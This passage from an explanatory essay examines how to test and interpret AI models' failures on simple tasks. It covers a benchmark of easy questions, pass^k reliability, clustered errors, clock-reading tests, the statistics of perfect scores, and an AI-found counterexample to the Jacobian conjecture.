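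Overconfidence Effect's *Jagged intelligence*, an anonymous blog post, replies that human ability is just as jagged. People are superb at some things and terrible at others, but don't notice because they use themselves as the standard. If "easy" means easy for people, people will look even by definition, and any solver with different strengths will look erratic. By a calculator's standard, someone who can recognise a bird in half a second but can't multiply two 13-digit numbers would look very uneven.

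This is a good answer to people surprised that AI can do advanced mathematics but fail at counting zeros. Those are different tasks, and only our experience with people suggests that anything able to do the first should be able to do the second. The answer is weaker against Mitchell, whose examples are pairs of problems that need the same method. Bhatia's model solved boards that take dozens of moves but failed on a board that takes one, a gap that exists whether we measure difficulty by human effort or by the number of moves.

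People's skills don't always carry over either. Most English speakers can recite the alphabet in a few seconds but struggle to say it backwards. Some schoolchildren would probably subtract the five small kiwis too. Mitchell's claim is about degree, so testing it means giving both people and models the original problem and the altered one, then comparing how much worse each group does. A drop in the models' scores alone shows that they generalise imperfectly, but not that they generalise worse than people.

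### Changing one condition at a time

Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, a tester has to rule out the test's format as the cause of its failure. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a case where this check changed the result. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether models could match verbs to their subjects in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." The models were nearly perfect without the words "near the cabinet", but with them did worse than chance and worse than people.

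Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the people had received instructions and the models had not. He showed a model two example sentences first, and it did at least as well as people. A missing grasp of grammar now seems a much less likely explanation, but the result doesn't settle why the first models failed, because Lakretz had used GPT-2 and a similar early model, while Lampinen used the much larger Chinchilla. Either the examples or the better model could explain the improvement. Testing Chinchilla with and without the examples would show how much the examples matter.

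The same approach works for each of the causes above.

| Possible cause | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How the input splits | Write 1 1 0 0 0 instead of 11000 |
| Unlikely answer | How common the right answer is | Encode an ordinary sentence and a jumbled one with the same cipher |
| Too little computation | Whether the model writes steps | Ask for the parity alone, then for the running answer after each digit |
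| Vision | Picture or text | Show a Go board as an image, then as rows of letters |
| Gaps in training | How far the case is from the usual ones | Start the 15-puzzle 1, 10 and 40 moves from the end |

Testers often find it hard to change only one thing at a time. Putting spaces between digits splits them into separate tokens, but it also makes the input longer and less like ordinary text, which is why Uzan and Pinter avoided such changes. Letting a model reason gives it more computation, but also lets it spell out a word or separate the digits. A tester who wants to know why GPT-5.2 failed on 11000 should try all four combinations of spaced or unspaced digits, with or without written steps. If spaces alone fix the error, tokenization was probably the cause. If the model needs written steps even when the digits are spaced, too little computation is the more likely cause. The tester should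 try each combination on many strings, several times each, because one success or failure may be luck.

If no change helps, the more likely explanation is that that particular model lacks the ability. Rabe and his co-authors came close to this result when they asked their two small models to spell words backwards. Supplying the spelling had more than doubled the score for counting letters, but neither model reversed any of the 100 words, and both kept writing them forwards, so hidden spelling was clearly not the only obstacle. The next change to try would be letting the models first write each word out one letter at a time.

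## What mistakes on simple tasks reveal about reliability and harder work

A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may be unable to count them, or it may usually count them correctly and have slipped this once. The wrong answer looks the same either way, so testers can tell which only by repeating the question and varying it. A model that can't count the mugs will miss the same question again and probably similar ones too, whereas one that slipped will probably be right next time. In the second case, it matters how often the model slips.

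### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated tries with two measures. The chance that a model succeeds at least once in *k* tries is pass@k, and the chance that it succeeds in all *k* is pass^k. If the model succeeds on a single try with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With one try, both equal *p*. As *k* grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero.

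| Right on a single try | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | practically 100% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | 99.6% | 98% |

If a model gets a task right half the time and its tries are independent, it scores about 94% on pass@4, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds, but only about 6% on pass^4, the chance that all four do. Pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the successful try, as tests can for a computer program. When a model does a job many times and nobody checks the results, pass^k is closer to what the user gets.

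### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a benchmark that applies pass^k to simple questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, describe how they built it. They began with elementary mistakes by AI that people had shared on X and Reddit, added material from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams, and sorted the result into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to meet three requirements:

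- It tests one skill only.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four tries. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.
- It is easy to explain, people can solve it with common sense or perception, and a leading model's failure on it looks absurd.

The finished exam has 544 prompts covering 20 skills. They form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The prompts in 79 families include an image.

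In one example, the solver sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. In another, the solver sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. This second question is simple but takes ten steps, since the solver must find five letters and name five colours. A solver with 99.5% accuracy at each step and independent errors would get the whole answer right about 95% of the time.

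Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the same seeds, more than a third of them had one wrong answer from the four raters, so people sometimes get even these easy questions wrong.

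Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without web search or code. Their strictest score is family pass^4. To pass a family, a model must answer all four prompts correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. They sampled each prompt six times. The usual estimate of pass^4 is the share of all possible sets of four samples that contain no errors. If one of the six answers is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible sets have no errors, so the estimate for that prompt falls to a third.

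The top five models scored 96–98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, and fifth-ranked Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Visual errors make up such a large share partly because 58% of the prompts contain an image, but the figures still imply that an image prompt produced roughly twice as many errors as a text prompt. Letting the models reason for longer reduced visual errors much less than errors on text and symbols, which fits the evidence that models often lose the count between seeing the objects and naming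 the number.

### Errors that come in clusters

If a model gets 97% of answers right and its errors are independent, it has an 88.5% chance of getting four in a row right and a 61.4% chance of getting 16. The leading models did much better than that.

| | Right on a single try | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, as reported | Average errors in a family with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
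| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% | 4.6 of 16 |
| Top five, average | about 97% | 61% | 85.8% | 3.4 of 16 |

The last column follows from the others. At 97.8% accuracy, Astra makes an average of 0.35 errors per 16 answers. All of those errors must fall in the 7.6% of families that it doesn't get completely right, so those families average about 4.6 errors each. If errors were independent, families with at least one error would average only about 1.2.

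Astra's errors, which affect one question in 45, are therefore concentrated in about ten families, where it gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong. It makes no errors in the remaining families, which make up more than 90% of the total.

These averages don't show how errors are distributed within a family. Four errors in 16 could mean that Astra misses one of the four prompts every time, which would suggest it can't do that version of the task, or that it misses each prompt once, which would suggest it can do the task but not consistently. A model with 97% accuracy would complete 88.5% of families if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt and its errors on different prompts were independent. That is close to the reported 85.8%, so repeated mistakes on the same prompts could explain most of the clustering.

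All of the top five also scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model could score 100% while missing one of the four prompts every time. In that case, the score wouldn't show that the models have the ability and only lack consistency.

The difference matters to users because asking again or taking the majority of several answers helps only when the model's answers vary. It also affects what a failure predicts. When errors cluster, one mistake is a good reason to expect more on similar questions but only weak evidence that the model will fail on different ones.

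People's mistakes cluster too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models short everyday problems, such as what happens to soup on a stove or on a table. Both could get one version right and a close variant wrong. When people saw the same problem twice, their odds of getting it wrong the second time were about 3.8 times higher if they had got it wrong the first time. So inconsistent answers to near-identical questions don't by themselves show that a model thinks differently from people, although they are still a fault in a tool.

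### A test made from failures

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed for Humanity's First Exam only if one of five models had already failed on it, so the exam leaves out the simple questions that all five reliably get right. The best models' 2–4% failure rate on the exam therefore can't be taken as their failure rate on simple questions in general.

Keeping only the questions that models sometimes get wrong can greatly inflate their measured error rate. Suppose testers write 1,000 simple questions and try each one 20 times, four times on each of five models. Each model gets 950 of the questions right 99.9% of the time and the other 50 right 90% of the time, so the error rate over all 1,000 is about 0.6%. The testers then keep only the questions that were answered wrong at least once. The chance of that is 2% for each of the easier questions and 88% for each of the harder ones, so they keep about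 19 of the 950 easier questions and 44 of the 50 harder ones. On the questions they keep, the same models have an error rate of about 7%, nearly twelve times the rate for the full set.

The size of the effect is unknown because it depends on how many seeds the panel answered perfectly and how far the newest models share the weaknesses of the five older ones. If their errors differ, the exam could leave out simple questions that only the new models fail. Future versions will have a similar filter. Google is running a contest until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong.

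Even with the filter, the exam still shows that the failures exist, what kinds they are and which models have fewer of them. The clustering is real for these questions, though a random sample of simple questions might show a different pattern.

### Old benchmarks with the faulty questions removed

Before the First Exam, evidence on simple questions usually came from older benchmarks on which models had stalled at around 95%. Researchers tended to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to harder tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether faulty questions were to blame.

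The researchers took questions from 15 such benchmarks and gave them to several leading models. A person examined each question where at least one model disagreed with the official answer. The researchers corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One discarded problem mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. They then recounted the models' errors.

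| Benchmark | Average errors per model before | After | Share of errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic in words) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The sceptics were right about most of the errors on SVAMP but wrong about nearly all of those on Winograd. In one Winograd question, someone stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" meant the pen instead of the coffee.

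Some of the real errors followed a pattern. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 pupils. It correctly divided to get 737, then added one more bus because there can't be a fraction of a bus. When Vendrow and colleagues generated more problems of this kind whose answers were prime numbers, the model made the same mistake in 20% of them. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first more than 85% of the time, and at least one did so after stating the right order. Other models had no difficulty with the same questions.

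In these cases, a single silly mistake predicted other failures, but only for the same model and the same form of question. The bus error gave anyone using that model to order buses, boxes or tins of paint a reason to check the rounding, but it wasn't evidence that Claude couldn't divide.

All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer of these errors. Faulty questions matter more now that models score closer to 100%. If five of the 544 prompts in the First Exam were ambiguous, each in a different family, they could lower a perfect model's family pass^4 score by up to 3.7 points. Vendrow and colleagues' method would not catch every such prompt, because they examined only the questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly.

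### Solving the hard version and missing the easy one

In 2024 Yang and colleagues tested language models against the common assumption that anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve an easier version of it. Their benchmark, ConsisEval, pairs each easy question with a strictly harder one. Their consistency score is the chance that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right. GPT-4 scored highest, at 92.2%, so it missed about one in 13 of the easy questions whose harder versions it had solved.

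The score means little without the model's accuracy on all the easy questions for comparison. If a model gets 85% of all the easy questions right but 92% of those whose harder partner it solved, solving the hard question is good evidence, though not proof, that it can solve the easy one. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is mainly of historical interest. The measure is still useful because it compares a model with its own performance rather than with what people find easy.

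An irrelevant detail can also make a model miss a problem it would otherwise solve, as the detail about small kiwis did. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured this effect on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. He wrote two versions of each problem, one of which included a passage, typically 37 words long, that did not affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions repeatedly. The passage lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost about 11 points and models with no reasoning mode lost about 14, a difference too small to be reliable.

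These problems are not easy for people, but Akimitsu separately had the models rate each one's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The passage did the most harm on the problems the models rated easiest.

| Model's own rating of the problem | Right without the passage | Right with it | Loss in points | Never solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
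| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

Part of this pattern arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when someone adds a distraction, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter. Without them, the losses would still be larger in the easiest quarter, at about 21 points compared with 11 in the hardest. But the trend became statistically uncertain as Akimitsu removed more of the problems that models rarely solved.

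As with the students' exam questions described earlier, the models' ratings predicted their success poorly, with a correlation of only −0.19 between rating and accuracy. In this study, "easy" means only that a model expected little trouble, so the results don't show that models' performance is especially fragile on problems humans find easy.

### How people react to easy mistakes

Unreliable answers would do less harm if users knew when to expect them. The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 study of this problem, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had consultants at Boston Consulting Group do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. On a task the researchers had chosen to lie outside those abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to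 reach the right answer than those without it.

The frontier is jagged because AI can do some tasks but not others that look equally hard to a person. The task that GPT-4 failed was a business case, not a trivial task. Later writers, including Kelly and colleagues, use the phrase for a starker contrast, in which AI succeeds at highly technical work but fails at things almost anyone can do.

One might expect these trivial failures at least to put people on their guard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions:

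1. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. For some participants the errors were in the simplest diagrams, and for others in the most complex.
2. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each. If it succeeded, they would earn 50 cents.
3. A computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool.

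Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time should bid up to 45 cents, and someone who expects 50% should bid up to 25.

People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. More errors reduced reliance only slightly. Bids fell by 6 cents, although the drop in the demonstrated success rate from 90% to 50% was worth 20 cents. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain why even the first group bid so little.

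Whether the tool made errors on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference to participants' bids. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Two other results suggest that errors on easy diagrams had some additional effect. These errors lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard diagrams did. And in an exploratory analysis of participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid clearly less than those who had seen five hard ones.

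Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. A calculator can't hold a conversation, but people still trust it with arithmetic. The pattern in their experiment was fairly easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of complexity. The average bid could also hide a sensible response, since someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

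Error patterns in real use are often harder to see. A user who watches a model read 20 charts correctly has no obvious way to know that it will misjudge a position in the next one. If people react mainly to the number of errors they have seen, as they did in this experiment, they will overtrust a model with few but tightly clustered errors on the tasks where those errors occur.

### Simple errors alongside research mathematics

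The models that miscount mugs are from the same generation as systems that have settled famous mathematical problems. Kelly and colleagues mention progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

These achievements and failures are compatible partly because a model needs only one successful try to solve a mathematics problem, while any mistake in routine work can cause trouble. Suppose a model finds a proof in 1% of its tries. With 500 independent tries, it has a 99.3% chance of finding the proof at least once, and a proof checker can discard the 495 or so failures. If a model misread 1% of a company's invoices, someone would have to reread them all to find the mistakes. Mathematics also rarely requires judging positions in a photograph,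 which accounted for a large share of the First Exam's errors.

If a model miscounts mugs, that is no reason to doubt a proof it wrote that a computer has checked, but the proof doesn't show that the model can be trusted with a stocktake.

Small errors add up over the steps of unsupervised work, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. On ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday office tasks from November 2026, the best model finished 62.5% of the tasks. If each task took 20 steps and a single error made it fail, a model that got 97.7% of steps right would finish about that share. The number of steps is an assumption, and the model may have failed some tasks because they required something it couldn't do at all.

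Because errors cluster, an average error rate per step can be badly misleading for a particular job. A model that gets text steps right 99.9% of the time and image steps right 90% of the time would finish a 50-step text job without error about 95% of the time. If ten of the 50 steps required reading an image, that would drop to about 34%. A weakness on a simple task carries over to harder work that includes the task if nothing catches the mistake.

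Mistakes of this kind may also be hard to catch by looking at the answer. In the half of Akimitsu's experiment that asked for explanations, the irrelevant passage cut accuracy from 62% to 49%. Yet the models gave explanations about as often as before, and their conclusions followed from their stated reasoning almost as often. A supervisor who only looked for gaps or contradictions in the reasoning would have approved most of the wrong answers.

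In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models generally made fewer simple errors. The order is less predictable among the leading models of late 2026, so scores on hard tests are a less dependable guide for buyers. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, but on the First Exam it completed 73.7% of families without a mistake, compared with Astra's 92.4%. Gemini 4 Neon also got more single answers right than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Faisal calls Google's flagship.

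## How to check a claim that a system has solved an easy problem

Because the ranking of the leading models depends on which easy tasks they face, nobody can check a bare claim that one of them has "solved" easy tasks. Anyone making such a claim should state four things:

1. Whose difficulty "easy" refers to (a program's, a model's or that of a particular group of people) and what measurements support it.
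2. What input, time and tools each solver had.
3. What success rate counts as solved, over how many trials, and whether the solver must succeed on every try.
4. How the tester chose the tasks, including any that the tester tried and dropped.

### Reading a clock

Most people learn to read an analogue clock at primary school and find it easy from then on. For a program, it depends on the input. If the program receives the angles of the hands, measured clockwise from 12, the task takes two lines of arithmetic. At *h* hours and *m* minutes,

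minute hand = 6*m* degrees

hour hand = 30*h* + *m*/2 degrees.

At 2:35 the minute hand is at 210° and the hour hand is at 60 + 17.5 = 77.5°. To recover the time, the program divides 210 by 6 to get 35 minutes. It then subtracts half the minutes from the hour hand's angle and divides by 30, which gives (77.5 − 17.5)/30 = 2. If it rounds this to the nearest whole number, it gets the right hour even when the hour hand's measured angle is off by almost 15°. Dividing the angle by 30 and dropping the fraction is riskier. At 2:58 the hour hand is at 89°, so a program that measured it one degree too high would report 3:58.

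Given only a photo, the program must first find the dial, work out which way up it is and tell the hands apart. If it swaps the hands at 2:35, it gets about 7:13.

The main test of whether AI models can read clocks is ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025. It has 180 clocks, and The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that 37 of them show impossible times. By the formulas above, for example, the hour hand can't point exactly at 3 when the minute hand points at 6. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page says that a model must decide whether the time is valid and, if it is, report everything the clock shows, which may include seconds and the date. In further questions, it must add time, turn a hand or change the time zone.

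The page calls reading clocks "trivial for humans", but its human baseline is 90.7%, so people got about one clock in 11 wrong. Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that the baseline at launch came from five people. The March score below is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the other two are from Illingworth.

| Date | Best model | Clocks read correctly |
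|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% |

The first score probably isn't comparable with the other two, because Safar seems to have left out the impossible clocks at first and counted them later. On a later version of the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 18.9%, and GPT-5 High went from 8.4% to 11.1%. The original scores match 19 and 12 correct answers out of the 143 valid clocks, while the later ones match 34 and 20 out of all 180. Counting the impossible clocks could also explain why the human baseline rose from 89.1% to 90.7%.

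If the later scores count the impossible clocks, a program that called every clock impossible would get 37 of 180 right, or 20.6%, which is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. GPT-5.6 Sol Max's score of 66.7% would mean 120 correct answers. If those included all 37 impossible clocks, the model read 83 of the 143 valid clocks correctly, or 58%.

A strict score also doesn't show how large the errors are. Stanford HAI reports that when models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

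The choice of times matters too. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues built an image generator that draws clocks at a requested time (*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, 2026). They checked its pictures with two general models and ItsAboutTime, a neural network made only for reading clocks, and counted how often each model's reading put both hands within 6° of their requested positions.

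| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |

These figures understate how well the readers did, because the generator sometimes drew the wrong time. Human readers matched the requested time in only 75.3% of a sample of the quarter-hour pictures. But ItsAboutTime did equally well on both sets of times, which suggests the pictures were about equally accurate and the general models were worse at reading the less common times. Someone who tested only quarter hours could have concluded that GPT-5.6 reads clocks almost as well as people.

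Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, found that two AI readers agreed on 96–97% of the dials in another set of generated pictures. The readers could still have made the same mistakes, and many of the clocks may have been easy to agree on because image generators tend to draw clocks at 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. When the prompt didn't specify a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

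How well a model reads a clock can depend as much on the clock's design as on the time shown. The newsletter post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer nearly perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but do much worse when it stops short, as hour hands usually do. Stanford HAI describes a study in which models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images got better at familiar styles but still did poorly on real photos, distorted dials and thin hands.

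"AI can read clocks" and "AI can't read clocks" are both too vague to check. The evidence does support the claim that in September 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, gave the right answer for about 120 of ClockBench's 180 clocks, while people averaged about 163. We can infer little from this about how the model would do on a particular station clock, or how well a specialised clock reader would do.

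### A perfect score in arithmetic

Suppose a developer says that a model "solves grade-school arithmetic" because it answered 300 sums without a mistake. If the model's true error rate is *e* and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. A model that gets one sum in 100 wrong would therefore have a 4.9% chance of a perfect score, or about one in 20.

By convention, the highest error rate that a perfect score allows at 95% confidence is the rate at which such a score would have a 5% chance. For *n* trials this is

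e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Trials without a mistake | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The leading models in Mohsenvand's multiplication test made no mistakes in 120 products, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2.5%. For 20-digit numbers alone, each model had only 20 products, so the limit is 14%. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no mistakes, or about 475 with one. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

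The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 sums are 30 basic questions in ten versions each, and the model gets either all or none of the versions of a question right, the test has only 30 independent trials. The error rate could then be as high as 9.5%. Asking one question 300 times limits the error rate only for that question.

The number of setups the developer tried also matters. Suppose 20 combinations of model and prompt each have an error rate of 1%. Each has about a 4.9% chance of a perfect score on 300 sums, so the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or about 63%. If the developer reports only that result, a system that gets 1% of sums wrong will appear to make no errors.

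Even a properly calculated limit applies only to the kind of sums in the test. If a tester picks whole numbers at random from 1 to 9,999, about 90% will have four digits and fewer than one in 1,000 will have a single digit. The result would provide almost no evidence about one-digit sums and none about ten-digit sums. Testers can avoid this by using the same number of sums at each length and reporting the results for each length separately. In Mohsenvand's test, gpt-oss-120b's results showed that length can matter a great deal.

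A random test can miss rare cases even when the lengths are right. In 4,382,716 + 5,617,284 = 10,000,000, the last column produces a carry that passes through all the others. If the digits are random, the last column has a 45% chance of producing a carry, and each of the other six has a 10% chance of adding up to exactly 9, so such a sum comes up about once in 2.2 million. A solver that failed only on these sums would almost certainly pass a random test, so the tester has to include some deliberately.

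A system's score can also depend on how the questions are worded. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and gave both versions to six models. When the new wording described things indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B dropped from 83.3% to 68.8%, while GPT-4o's score barely changed. In mathematics, average accuracy fell by about five points.

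These were older models, and the test had only about 17 questions per subject. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, some of which may have been less clear than the originals. The study therefore doesn't show how much today's models would lose on arithmetic, but it shows why people who make claims about arithmetic should say whether the questions were bare sums or word problems, and whether anyone tried other wordings.

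Questions a model has already seen can also make it look better than it is. In the same study, Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for MMLU questions and found three of nine elementary mathematics questions with their answers. Testing with newly generated sums avoids this problem.

Faulty questions, like those that Vendrow and colleagues found in GSM8K, make a perfect score harder to interpret. Stanford HAI says that 42% of that test's questions are invalid, but its chart labels this figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If so, reviewers confirmed 21 faulty questions, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the whole test is faulty. If any of the official answers to those 21 are wrong, a score of 100% is suspicious, because a model that calculates correctly should give different answers to them.

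One checkable claim is that a named model, without tools, correctly answered all of 300 new additions, split equally among lengths from one to six digits. If so, its error rate on that mix is probably below 1%.

### An easy open problem

When AI solves an open math problem, people sometimes reply that the problem must have been easy. They could mean that the solution was easy to find, is easy to check, or seems easy now that someone has explained it. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in July 2026, shows how much these meanings can differ.

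The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and use addition and multiplication to produce the same number of new ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, two different inputs very close to that point can't give the same output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs anywhere can give the same output, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

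Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a short post on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he used Anthropic's model Fable 5. His counterexample is a map from three numbers to three numbers, so it disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open.

The counterexample is very easy to check. Terence Tao gives the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, along with three inputs that produce the same output:

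- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

The third number in the output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are the numbers in the input. For the second input, this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the other two inputs also give 0. The rest of the check is similar, except that the determinant takes more algebra. It is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with the proof software Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

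Finding the map was much harder. The map has degree 7, so its determinant could have had degree up to 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant had to be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299 conditions instead of 1,329, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. With so many more conditions than adjustable coefficients, Tao thought the map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

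This rules out an easy search through random polynomials, but a good idea could still have made the map easier to find. Decades without a counterexample also don't show exactly how hard it was to find one, because mathematicians who believed the conjecture would have tried to prove it instead. Anyone claiming that finding the map was easy for Fable would need to state how many attempts it made, how much help it had and how many other problems it had failed to solve with similar effort. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

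In hindsight, part of the counterexample looks simple. Tao explains it by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Any of the three factors of the cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), for example, could have been the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same product. But someone who knows that the linear factor is close to *x* − 1 can tell which it was. A counterexample needs an operation like this, which can be undone near any one input but not overall.

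This multiplication map, however, has more than three dimensions. Tao cuts it down to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, though he says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why this works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, show that simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not the numbers in front of them. Tao's construction does produce those numbers. But he worked out his explanation when the map was already known, so the explanation's simplicity is poor evidence that the map was easy to find.

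A problem counts as open if nobody has found a published solution, even if few people have tried to solve it. Some open problems are probably easy and have only lacked attention. Tao has made this point about the more than 1,000 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some are famous and have defeated many experts, while others appeared once in an old paper and attracted little or no further work. He has described many of the neglected ones as low-hanging fruit that suited the AI tools of the time, and AI's early successes came largely from that group. He also warned that it is hard to tell which group a problem belongs to without an expert search of the literature.

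### Rating difficulty before the test

People often decide how easy a task is after seeing how AI did, which leads to two opposite mistakes. If the AI fails, they call the task easy because it looks like something a child could do, without checking how many people get it right. For example, ClockBench called its task "trivial", which overstated how easy it was even for its own human testers. If the AI succeeds, they decide that the task can't have needed much intelligence. This is called the AI effect.

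Both habits can change the conclusion without changing the results. Suppose people rate 50 tasks easy and 50 hard beforehand, and an AI then solves 45 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones.

| How an observer labels the tasks | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| As rated before the test | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| After calling all 20 solved hard tasks easy | 65 of 70 (93%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
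| After calling 15 failed hard tasks easy | 45 of 65 (69%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |

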